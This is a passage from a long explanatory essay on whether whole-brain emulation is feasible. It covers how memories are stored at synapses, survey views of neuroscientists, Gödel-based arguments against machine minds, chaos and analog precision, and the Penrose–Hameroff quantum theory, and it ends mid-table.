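It is also hard to explain through DNA methylation how learning can strengthen only some of a neuron's thousands of synapses. A mark in the nucleus could easily change the whole cell, but there is no known way for it to record which synapses to strengthen.

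In other experiments, changing particular synapses did change particular memories. Many synapses are on dendritic spines, which are small bumps on a neuron's dendrites. Researchers erased a motor skill by using light to weaken the spines that had grown stronger during learning. In another experiment, two fear memories involved overlapping groups of neurons, and weakening the synapses for one memory removed it but left the other intact. That is hard to explain if the memories are stored in the cell bodies.

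The synaptic theory is incomplete. Researchers have hardly ever created a memory by making the right synaptic changes in an animal that never had the experience. The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall says in BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* that much of the machinery of memory is in how excitable neurons are, which a connectome doesn't show. Describing excitability might take only a few numbers per neuron, so it would add little to the size of a model, but a scan that didn't capture it could miss a lot of what memory depends on.

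### How a synapse stays strong

Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, identified two proteins that may keep a synapse strong as its molecules are replaced. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses, and KIBRA holds it at the strengthened ones. The researchers strengthened some synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus and, three hours later, added a drug that keeps the two proteins apart. The strengthening disappeared over the next four hours, while a separate set of synapses in the same slices did not change.

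They also taught mice to avoid part of a rotating arena where they received shocks. Some of the mice got the drug the next day, and two days later they no longer avoided the shock zone.

Mice born without PKMζ can still form memories, which for years made the enzyme look unimportant. In *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues show that a related enzyme takes over in these mice. When they removed both enzymes from the hippocampus, mice still learned within a session but did not remember the next day.

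In *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026) erased four-week-old memories in mice, with five mice per group. Their model suggests that KIBRA and PKMζ form clusters in which new molecules replace old ones, so the cluster lasts longer than its individual molecules.

Independent tests would help, because all three papers come from largely the same group and *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that KIBRA also stabilises several other proteins. If the group is right, its results mostly support the case for emulation. They tie long-term memory to the strength of particular synapses, and PKMζ increases with the amount of strengthening. A scan might then estimate a synapse's strength by labelling two proteins, without recording every molecule.

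Scientific American's *Brain Scientists Finally Discover the Glue that Makes Memories Stick* reports that only a few percent of a neuron's roughly 10,000 synapses are strengthened. The labels would therefore have to reliably pick out a few hundred synapses per neuron.

### What deep cooling rules out

For some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, then halt the circulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out in *What are memories made of?* that long-term memories can survive this. Long-term memories therefore can't consist of continuous electrical activity.

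This also answers Jones's complaint that a scan of a dead brain can't show the electrical state and ion gradients of a living one. A brain can lose its electrical activity and restart with its memories intact, so an emulation probably doesn't need a record of the last moment's activity.

But deep cooling doesn't show that molecules are irrelevant, because a memory stored in them could survive the operation. Cold slows chemical reactions, and proteins, RNA and marks on DNA can all remain in place until the patient warms up.

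One result suggests that molecules matter. In mature hippocampal neurons, dendritic spines disappear when the cells are cooled and return in the same places when they are rewarmed. Something must mark those places in the meantime, and a scan of the cold neuron's shape might not show it.

### Why learning is harder to copy than firing

A model of learning has to cover changes that build on one another for years, whereas a model of firing needs to be accurate only over milliseconds.

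| Change | Timescale | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Milliseconds | Voltages and ion channels |
| Brief changes at a synapse | Fractions of a second to seconds | Recent activity at that synapse |
| Early strengthening | Up to a few hours | Proteins already there |
| Late strengthening | Days, weeks or longer | New proteins and, for the longest-lasting changes, gene activity |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to months | New structures and the neuron's activity |

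Plasticity rules describe these changes. One well-known example, the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro rule, is roughly

change in strength = η × x × y × (y − θ),

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is the speed of learning. The synapse gets stronger if y is above the threshold θ and weaker if it is below. The threshold itself rises when the receiving neuron has been very active.

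Neuromodulators can push real synapses towards strengthening or weakening. Abraham and colleagues also describe evidence that a weakly stimulated synapse can use proteins that the cell made in response to strong stimulation elsewhere, even when the two stimulations are hours apart. A rule that considers only the two neurons at a synapse would miss this.

Small errors in the rule can also accumulate. If a model strengthens a synapse by an extra 1% every day and nothing corrects it, the synapse will be about 38 times too strong after a year. Brains have mechanisms that keep activity within limits, and a model would need accurate versions of them.

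The microscopes that show synapses in the most detail require dead tissue, so researchers can image each synapse at only one point in time. To work out the rule by which synapses change, they would need to measure the same synapse at least twice, at different times. They can scan trained and untrained animals and compare the averages, but that doesn't show how any one synapse changed.

Researchers can also watch spines in living mice for weeks, though only in small areas and with little molecular detail. Even the rate of spine turnover is uncertain. Estimates for mouse cortex range from 4% a month to 40% in eight days, possibly because some methods of viewing the brain disturb it.

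One way around this is to leave learning out. A model with fixed synapses could still use the knowledge stored in its wiring. A good enough copy of an adult might recognise faces, understand speech and keep a phone number in mind as long as its neurons stayed active. But it could not remember a conversation the next day or get better at a job. If the model also left out the brief changes at synapses, its behaviour might go wrong within seconds or minutes.

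Fixed synapses would be much worse for an emulation without memories, because it would start out like an infant and stay that way. Accurate learning therefore matters more if the memories are lost, since the emulation would need learning rules that work for years to grow up, while an adult copy could manage with cruder ones.

### What neuroscientists think

*What are memories made of?* reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists from late 2024. Of these, 33 came from a list of researchers who study the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 from the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 230 answered every required question. Their main answers were:

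- 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular detail.
- 45.6% thought someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed.
- The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain retains enough information to decode at least some memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median hides a real split.
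- The median chance that an emulation could reproduce an animal's memories was 40% if researchers had a structural map of its brain but recordings only from other animals of its species. With recordings from the same animal, it was 62%.

Most respondents also thought reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of individual molecules in at least some cases. This is consistent with the 70.5% figure, because someone may need to identify a synapse's receptors to know how strong it is. Most thought atomic detail was unnecessary.

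The survey also asked when an emulation of each species would exist. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is about 60 years later than Sandberg's median. But the survey defined an emulation as a copy that responds indistinguishably from the original brain, a much higher standard than emulating a generic human mind. The answers are also only the opinions of the 12% of memory researchers and 7% of conference participants who replied. Respondents who knew more about memory were not significantly more or less confident that a preserved brain would keep readable memories.

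### Could a scan reveal the molecules indirectly?

Proponents can argue that a scan doesn't have to record every molecule, even if molecules matter. Neurons of the same type tend to have similar receptors and ion channels, so knowing a neuron's type may be enough to infer many of the details a scan misses. The size of a spine roughly indicates the strength of its synapse, and labeling a few proteins could improve the estimate.

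The gap between 40% and 62% in the survey suggests that many neuroscientists doubt this would be enough. They think recordings of an individual would add information missing from its brain structure and the typical properties of its cells.

DNA methylation would be the hardest case, since electron microscopes and protein labels don't show it, and nobody has a practical way to read it in every neuron while also tracing the wiring. Methylation occurs mostly at about 56 million sites in a human cell, counting both copies of the genome. Storage would be manageable, since one bit per site for 86 billion neurons comes to about 0.6 exabytes, far less than the images of a whole brain. A well-preserved brain should keep its DNA, so researchers could read the methylation later with a better method.

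Three experiments would test whether molecules can be inferred:

1. **Predicting strength.** Researchers measure synapses and excitability in living tissue, preserve and scan it, and ask another team to predict the measurements from the scan. The second team tries with cell types alone, then adds spine sizes and protein labels. The labels are good enough when the errors are smaller than the synapses' own variation from one signal to the next.
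2. **Reading a memory.** Researchers teach each of 20 mice one of two routes through a maze, and another team guesses from the scans which route each mouse learned. Guessing at random would give 15 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time.
3. **Predicting learning.** A model built from a scan of one animal has to predict how similar living animals will change with new training, over weeks as well as minutes.

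Copying a particular person requires success in the first two. If the maze test kept failing when researchers used every available protein label but succeeded once they added DNA marks, Gallistel would probably be right about where memories are stored. Researchers would then have to read those marks to copy an individual.

Neither result would refute the argument for a latest date. That argument depends on the third test, where modellers have an advantage because the rules by which human neurons learn are probably much the same in everyone, even though each person's memories are unique. Researchers can therefore study those rules in many brains, in tissue from surgery and in neurons grown from human cells, rather than having to recover them from the one brain they scan.

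A sceptic could refute the latest date only by showing that learning depends on so much molecular detail that no practical model can reproduce it, even approximately. The evidence from Purkinje cells, sea slugs and KIBRA doesn't show that. But nobody has a set of learning rules that works for weeks in a whole mammalian brain, so it is still very uncertain when an emulation could learn like a human.

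## Does logic or mathematics show that a computer cannot reproduce a brain?

A few philosophers, mathematicians and biologists think they can show, from logic or from general facts about living things, that brains do something no computer can reproduce. If they are right, better scans and faster computers won't help. This differs from the objection that memory or learning may depend on molecules that today's scans miss, since a better scan might still capture them.

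### Impossible and merely expensive

Nobody will ever build a computer fast enough to simulate every molecule in a brain in real time, but a slower one with enough memory would eventually finish the simulation. By contrast, no program can solve an uncomputable problem, however long it runs.

Alan Turing's halting problem is the standard example. Suppose a program H could examine any program and correctly report whether it will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H reports. If H reports that D stops, D runs forever, and if H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

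Only an infinite set of questions can be uncomputable, because a program can contain any finite list of answers. People say and do only a finite number of things in their lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that a critic used this point against the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who replied that a copy has to match what a living person could still do, not only what they end up doing.

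Lucas's reply is fair. A table of answers for every possible conversation of 20 remarks, with 1,000 options for each remark, would need 10⁶⁰ entries. A sceptic must therefore show that people can respond to an open-ended range of situations in ways that no program of realistic size could match.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

In 1936, Turing and Alonzo Church independently made the idea of a step-by-step procedure precise. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis is that such a machine can compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. Most logicians accept it, partly because several quite different definitions of computability turned out to cover exactly the same functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*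 explains.

People sometimes cite the Church-Turing thesis as proof that a computer can simulate a brain. Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, argues that this is a mistake, because the thesis does not imply that the physical world is computable. The argument for brain emulation needs a separate, physical thesis that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, trace this physical thesis to the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram. Chalmers relies on much the same claim when he infers that people will be able to emulate a brain.

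Sceptics have to deny the physical thesis, at least for brains, and physicists might one day find that it is false. Copeland and Shagrir describe several theoretical exceptions:

- A wave can start from computable conditions and evolve into a state that no program can calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.
- No general method can tell whether a material has a certain gap in its energy levels, given only a description of how its particles interact. A computer might still be able to simulate each material.
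- An observer who enters a rotating black hole along the right path could receive the result of an endless computation on Earth within an hour of their own time.

None of these looks much like a brain. Copeland and Shagrir also state a stronger thesis, that a computer can calculate every physical aspect of any system's behaviour. They write that there is "not a shred of evidence" against it in the actual universe, but they think it is premature to call it true. The physical thesis is therefore a reasonable but unproven assumption.

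Even if brains could do things that no Turing machine can compute, computers might still reach human level. Chalmers points out, in a later reply to his critics, that the mathematical limits apply to what a computer can calculate, not to what it can build. A computer that controlled laboratory equipment might assemble a device that used the same uncomputable process as the brain.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

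Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose argue that human mathematicians are a counterexample. Their argument uses formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer can apply these rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to express statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers. For any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, he could construct a sentence G(S) that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence." If S proved G(S), it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G(S). A consistent S therefore cannot prove G(S), and since this is what G(S) states, G(S) is true.

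Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used this result against the idea that minds are machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a machine has all of a person's mathematical abilities.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
3. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(S).
4. The person can see that G(S) is true.
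5. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Engineers could add G(S) to the machine's axioms, but that would create a new system with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas thought he could refute each proposed machine model of the mind by finding one thing the machine couldn't do. He did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything.

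### Can people know that they are consistent?

The weak point is the claim that the person can see that G(S) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(S) is true *if* S is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G(S) is true, the person has to know that S is consistent. But S is supposed to capture all of the person's mathematical ability, so it may be as complicated as a brain.

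Chalmers (1995, *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*) thinks that if a sound system (one that proves only truths) captured our reasoning, we should expect to be unable to tell that it was sound. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help to find the Gödel sentence, G(S), of a very complicated system S. They might, but a person with helpers is a larger system than S, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a larger system from proving G(S).

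Human reasoning might also be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one published a refutation for 11 years. Lucas answered that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement.

That is true of a system that draws every possible conclusion from its axioms. But a brain or a computer program can hold two conflicting beliefs and never combine them, so it can be unsound and still be very good at mathematics.

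Penrose (1996) replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. He thought it implausible that they follow an algorithm too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound, because natural selection would have had to produce that algorithm even though our ancestors had no use for advanced set theory.

However, an emulation copies a particular brain, which makes mistakes and eventually dies, rather than an ideal mathematician. Penrose concedes that it may not seem unreasonable to suppose that actual mathematicians could be computational even though their ideal is not. He objects that it would then be hard to explain how they get so close to the ideal. This difficulty raises a good question about mathematics, but it does not prove that no computer could match an actual mathematician.

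### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* contains a subtler argument, which does not require anyone to inspect a complicated system and see that it is sound. In Chalmers's simplified version, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound. The system F′, which is F plus the statement "F captures my reasoning", must be sound too.
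3. So G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just reached G(F′) using only my own reasoning and the supposition that F captures it, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is the claim "I know that I am sound". Suppose a sentence G amounts to "I do not believe G." A reasoner that believed G would believe something false. So if the reasoner is sound, it does not believe G, which makes G true. A reasoner that is certain of its own soundness will therefore conclude that G is true. But then it believes G, so it has contradicted itself.

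That reasoning doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer. Complete confidence in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction either way, so Penrose can't attribute the contradiction to the assumption that a formal system captures human thought.

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner asserts only statements of the form "this computation never stops." The sentence "I do not believe G" does not have that form, so the reasoner would never have to assert it.

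Most logicians who have tried to write out Penrose's argument in full have not been persuaded by it. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that its premises seem inconsistent unless their notions of truth and knowability are restricted, which causes other problems. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument.

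Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) constructs a natural formal system that proves Gödel's either-or conclusion but can neither prove nor refute either half. Penrose's argument is invalid in that system.

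### An emulation copies a mechanism

Penrose's first argument treats the machine as a set of axioms and rules of inference that a mathematician could check one by one. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a whole brain would instead take in a mathematical statement, run for a while and output "yes" or "no". Logicians could in theory construct a formal system with the same outputs, but its rules might be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

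An emulation does follow rules, but they describe things like voltages and synapses, not valid steps in a proof. If a faulty circuit makes a pocket calculator give 7 × 8 = 54, an accurate simulation of the circuit would also give 54. The simulation would follow the rules of electronics correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong.

Similarly, an accurate emulation of Lucas would feel as certain as he does that G(S) is true. For the emulation to behave differently, some part of his brain would have to do something that no computable rule for neurons or molecules could reproduce. Lucas's argument does not identify any such part. Penrose accepts that the brain must do something uncomputable and hopes to find such a process in undiscovered physics.

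The argument also sets a standard that most people don't meet, since few can follow Gödel's proof. Chalmers's definition of AI requires only average human intelligence, so an emulation that could hold down a job but never see the truth of its own Gödel sentence would still be human-level AI. Lucas says that people who don't understand the theorem are no more machines than those who do, but even if he is right, a copy could match their behaviour.

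### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. The hypothesis is one of hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

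Alpöge chose the general approach, but in a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

These results make it much less tempting to think that mathematical insight requires more than computation. In 1996 Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold even a simple conversation that sounded intelligent. He also found it extremely hard to see how AI developers could produce an algorithm that handled subtle mathematics. Developers have since done something close to this by training large networks, without knowing in detail what algorithm the training produces.

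The new proof does not affect the logic of the argument, though. Lean is a formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines can prove the theorems of formal systems. A program that tried every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though probably not in any practical amount of time. Their argument concerns statements that a system cannot prove, such as its own Gödel sentence, and the new proof provides no example of one.

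A defender of Penrose could also credit Alpöge with whatever understanding the work required. This is hard to reconcile with how mathematicians came to accept the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians accept the proof because they trust the programs that checked it.

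The proof also illustrates how an unsound machine can be capable. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Claude can make mistakes, like any language model, but Lean accepts only valid steps. Human mathematicians also make mistakes and rely on others to catch them.

### Would infinitely precise synapses help?

Another argument starts from the fact that quantities in the brain vary continuously, whereas a digital computer rounds every number. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved that this difference could matter in theory. An artificial neural network can compute only what a Turing machine can if its connection strengths are all fractions, such as 3/8, but it can compute more if they can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits.

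The additional power comes from information hidden in the digits. Imagine a list of all possible programs and a connection strength w, written in binary as 0.b₁b₂b₃…, where bₙ is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it doesn't. No program can compute w. But a network that somehow contained it could solve the halting problem by reading off the digits:

1. Check whether w is at least ½. If so, the first digit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
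2. Subtract ½ if the digit was 1, then double what is left.
3. Repeat to get the next digit.

Each doubling also doubles any error, so after n digits the original error is 2ⁿ times as large. If noise disturbs w by one part in a thousand, the network can read about ten digits before the answers become meaningless. The highest estimate that Sandberg and Bostrom collected for a real synapse was five bits.

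In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under broad assumptions, noise removes the whole advantage. A noisy analog network can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states could also recognise, and an ordinary computer can easily imitate such a machine. Maass and Sontag then showed that with common kinds of noise, including noise that follows a bell curve, the network can't recognise even all of those patterns.

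Siegelmann found that randomness can restore some of the advantage if a network contains something like a biased coin whose exact probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. The network would have to learn the digits of that probability by tossing the coin, and learning n binary digits takes roughly 4ⁿ tosses. Twenty digits would take about a trillion tosses, or about 350 years at 100 tosses a second. The probability could not drift by one part in a million during that time, and no synapse is that stable.

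A digital emulation therefore needs only enough precision to keep its rounding errors well below the brain's own noise. Ordinary 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits, are probably more than enough for most quantities.

### Chaos and typical futures

Chaos, in which tiny differences keep growing, is a more realistic worry than infinite precision. A simple example is the rule

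next x = 4 × x × (1 − x),

where x is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose x stands for the state of a brain, and a scan measures it as 0.3001 when it is really 0.3.

| Step | Original brain | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

After 14 steps the copy is useless for predicting the original. But if random noise had nudged the original by 0.0001 at the start, the original would have followed the right-hand column too, so the copy's future is one the original could easily have had. The two also behave alike in the long run, since from almost any starting value the sequence averages 0.5 and half its values are above 0.5.

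An emulation of a person might therefore order tea on a day when the original would have ordered coffee. Its orders would suggest failure only if it chose something the person would never drink, or chose tea far more often than they would.

Chaos is also different from uncomputability. In this example, the error doubles at each step on average, so predicting 100 steps further takes about 100 more binary digits of the starting value, which a computer can easily handle. Nobody could measure a brain that precisely, but an emulation doesn't have to predict one particular future.

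Chaos does make it important to get the rules right. If we replace the 4 in the formula with 3.82, x keeps varying irregularly. At 3.83, it settles into a repeating cycle of three values, roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. An error of 0.01 in the rule can therefore produce behaviour that the original would never show, and averaging over a longer run won't remove the difference. For emulation, this makes errors in the plasticity rules more dangerous than small errors in a neuron's voltage at the moment of the scan.

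### Are brains too complex for mathematics?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Their case does not depend on Gödel's theorem:

1. To engineer human-level intelligence, people would need a mathematical model of the system that produces it, good enough for a computer to emulate that system.
2. This system, the human brain and body, is a complex system.
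3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically to that standard.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system with many parts, where the kinds of parts can change over time and the parts interact differently in different contexts. A flow of energy keeps the system going, and its past is not a representative sample of its future. Economies, ecosystems and the weather are typical examples. Landgrebe and Smith accept that models can approximate some aspects of such systems, but not well enough to reproduce their full behaviour. In particular, they expect a model trained on data to fail when the system does something the data did not include.

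This explains well why it is so hard to predict what a person or an economy will do from patterns in past behaviour. The same warning applies to brain models that researchers have merely fitted to recordings.

The argument is much weaker against copying a brain part by part. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. No general method can predict whether any given pattern will eventually die out. Yet a very short program can reproduce every pattern exactly by applying the same rule to each square. The programmer can write it without a formula for the whole pattern, using only a model of one square and its neighbours.

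Landgrebe and Smith could reply that neurons, unlike squares on a grid, don't follow fixed rules. Brains grow new synapses, and a neuron responds differently when its chemical surroundings change. But a program can add synapses as it runs and model the surroundings. If the rules for neurons keep changing, modellers can look for more stable rules among the molecules that cause the changes, since the laws that govern molecules stay the same when a person learns.

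Modelling all those molecules may take an impractical amount of computation, but then the argument becomes the objection from biological detail, which depends on whether brains have scale separation. Only experiments can settle that. Chalmers gives a similar answer to the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who suggested that the brain's complexity might put emulation out of reach. Chalmers allows a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He says these are guesses, but he treats complexity as a cause of delay rather than as an impossibility.

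A commenter on a review of the book at Astral Codex Ten objected that the argument proves too much, because anything mathematically impossible for a computer must also be impossible for a human. Another replied that someone can believe the brain is entirely physical without believing that the laws of physics are computable. The reply is right, so the objection isn't decisive. But to use this reply, Landgrebe and Smith would need evidence that the physics of brains is uncomputable, and the complexity of brains isn't evidence of that.

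### Can a computer model something that makes itself?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a more specific claim in his book *Life Itself* (1991). An organism makes its own machinery, whereas a factory's machines are usually made somewhere else. Enzymes turn food into the materials of the cell, other processes use those materials to replace the enzymes, and the organism has to maintain those processes too. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", meaning that everything that does the making is itself made inside the system.

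He represented this as a loop of mathematical functions, each produced by another in the loop. He argued that no program can capture the whole loop, because a program's instructions must come from outside it, and a computer trying to work out which function produces which would go round the loop forever. He concluded that every organism must have at least one model that a computer cannot simulate.

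Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that Rosen's central proof fails. A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied that they had misunderstood Rosen's definitions. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart tried to express the loop in the lambda calculus, the notation that Church used to define computability, in which functions can act on themselves. María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues answered that this did not capture what Rosen meant. The dispute is partly about what counts as a model of life, and it is not fully resolved.

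An emulation can avoid the problem by following the loop through time. Suppose enzymes A and B each produce the other, 10% of each breaks down every hour, and each produces new molecules of the other equal to 10% of its own amount. Then

next A = 0.9 × A + 0.1 × B

next B = 0.9 × B + 0.1 × A.

If there are 100 units of enzyme A and 50 of enzyme B, an hour later there are 95 and 55, and the amounts slowly approach 75 each. Each enzyme exists only because the other makes it, but this doesn't stop the computer from calculating the next amounts from the present ones. Likewise, the enzymes a cell has now make the ones it will have later.

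Rosen's supporters can say that these equations leave out what makes an organism alive, because the programmer still supplies the rules. That may be a good reason not to call the simulation alive, but it counts against emulation only if the missing feature changes what the brain does. Rosen's argument does not imply any measurable difference between a real neuron and an accurate simulation of how its chemistry changes over time.

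## Do quantum physics or consciousness put the brain beyond a computer?

Penrose expects to find an uncomputable process in the brain, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it is the collapse of quantum states inside neurons. If they are right, a digital emulation would fail however fast the computer. Most other quantum theories of the brain, even if true, would not rule out digital emulation.

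### Quantum effects are computable

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of different states, such as a particle being in two places. Between measurements, the superposition changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which an ordinary computer can solve to any chosen accuracy. A measurement gives one result at random. Quantum theory gives the probability of each result, so a program can reproduce those probabilities with random numbers.

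The difficulty is the amount of memory and computation that a quantum simulation can require. Entangled particles cannot be fully described separately, and a full description of n two-state particles can take 2ⁿ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, El Capitan's fast memory could hold the state of 48 such particles, and a 49th would double the memory needed. Quantum computers could simulate many of these systems with far fewer resources, but they cannot solve any problem that an ordinary computer could not solve even with unlimited time and memory.

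What an emulation would need therefore depends on how brains use quantum physics:

- **Effects within single molecules** would cost almost nothing extra. If a quantum effect speeds up a chemical reaction, the model needs only the reaction's measured rate.
- **Large entangled states** that influence firing could make an emulation unaffordable on ordinary computers. It might have to run on a quantum computer, which charts of ordinary chip speeds do not cover.
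- **New, uncomputable physics** would rule out an exact emulation on either kind of computer.

### The Penrose–Hameroff theory

Microtubules are hollow protein tubes, about 25 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. They consist of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, argue that microtubules also perform quantum computations. Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction or "Orch OR", works roughly like this:

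1. A tubulin can be in either of two electrical states or in a superposition of both. Its atomic nuclei are in slightly different places in the two states.
2. Signals arriving at synapses organise superpositions across many microtubules, and entanglement spreads them to other neurons.
3. The combined state evolves according to the Schrödinger equation.
4. Each arrangement of the nuclei curves space-time slightly differently, which makes the superposition unstable. It eventually collapses into one arrangement without anyone measuring it.
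5. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the resulting tubulin states influence whether neurons fire.

The average time before collapse is

τ ≈ ħ / E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is roughly the energy needed to pull one copy of the displaced mass away from the other against their gravity. A single isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a cat would collapse almost instantly.

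Hameroff and Penrose originally chose τ = 25 milliseconds, to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second. That requires E to be about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. Separating one carbon nucleus from its copy contributes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so the superposition must include about 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as 9,200 carbon atoms, which gives about 40 billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose calculate 20 billion, which is close enough for a rough estimate. If 0.1% of the tubulins in each neuron take part, the superposition must span 20,000 neurons.

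Every step of this calculation is computable. In the current version of the theory, the moment of collapse is random, like radioactive decay. The only non-computable part of the theory is the choice of which state survives. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that "some non-computational new physics" may guide that choice, but they give no equation for it. They expect it mainly because of Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem.

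They also say that contact with the surroundings would make the result random and completely mask any uncomputable influence. So even by their account, brains can use the new physics only if superpositions stay isolated until gravity collapses them.

### Can superpositions last in warm tissue?

Superpositions are fragile because of decoherence. If a particle's position affects how a passing ion moves, the ion carries away information about that position, and the superposition is effectively lost.

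Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly superpositions are lost in brains. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all those ions on both sides at once, and a single collision that revealed where one of them was would end the superposition. Tegmark found that one ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first such collision would come a million times sooner, after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

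Max Tegmark found that an electrical disturbance in a microtubule could be in two places at once for only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thinking and moving take hundredths of a second or longer, so he concluded that the brain is not a quantum computer.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed about firing neurons but objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong microtubule model. His formula for microtubules is

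τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s),

where a is the distance to the nearest ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of charges in superposition, q is the charge of an electron, and s is the distance between the two superposed positions. The constants ε₀ and k come from electromagnetism and heat physics.

Tegmark set the separation s to at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule. In Orch OR the nuclei move only about their own width, a distance roughly ten million times smaller, so the superposition should last about ten million times longer. After also correcting for tubulin's electrical properties, Hagan and colleagues estimated a duration of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They thought ordered water and a protein gel around the microtubules might extend this to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

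They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what normally happens. This is a fair criticism of the formula, but it doesn't show that superpositions in the brain actually last long.

| Estimate | What is in superposition | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
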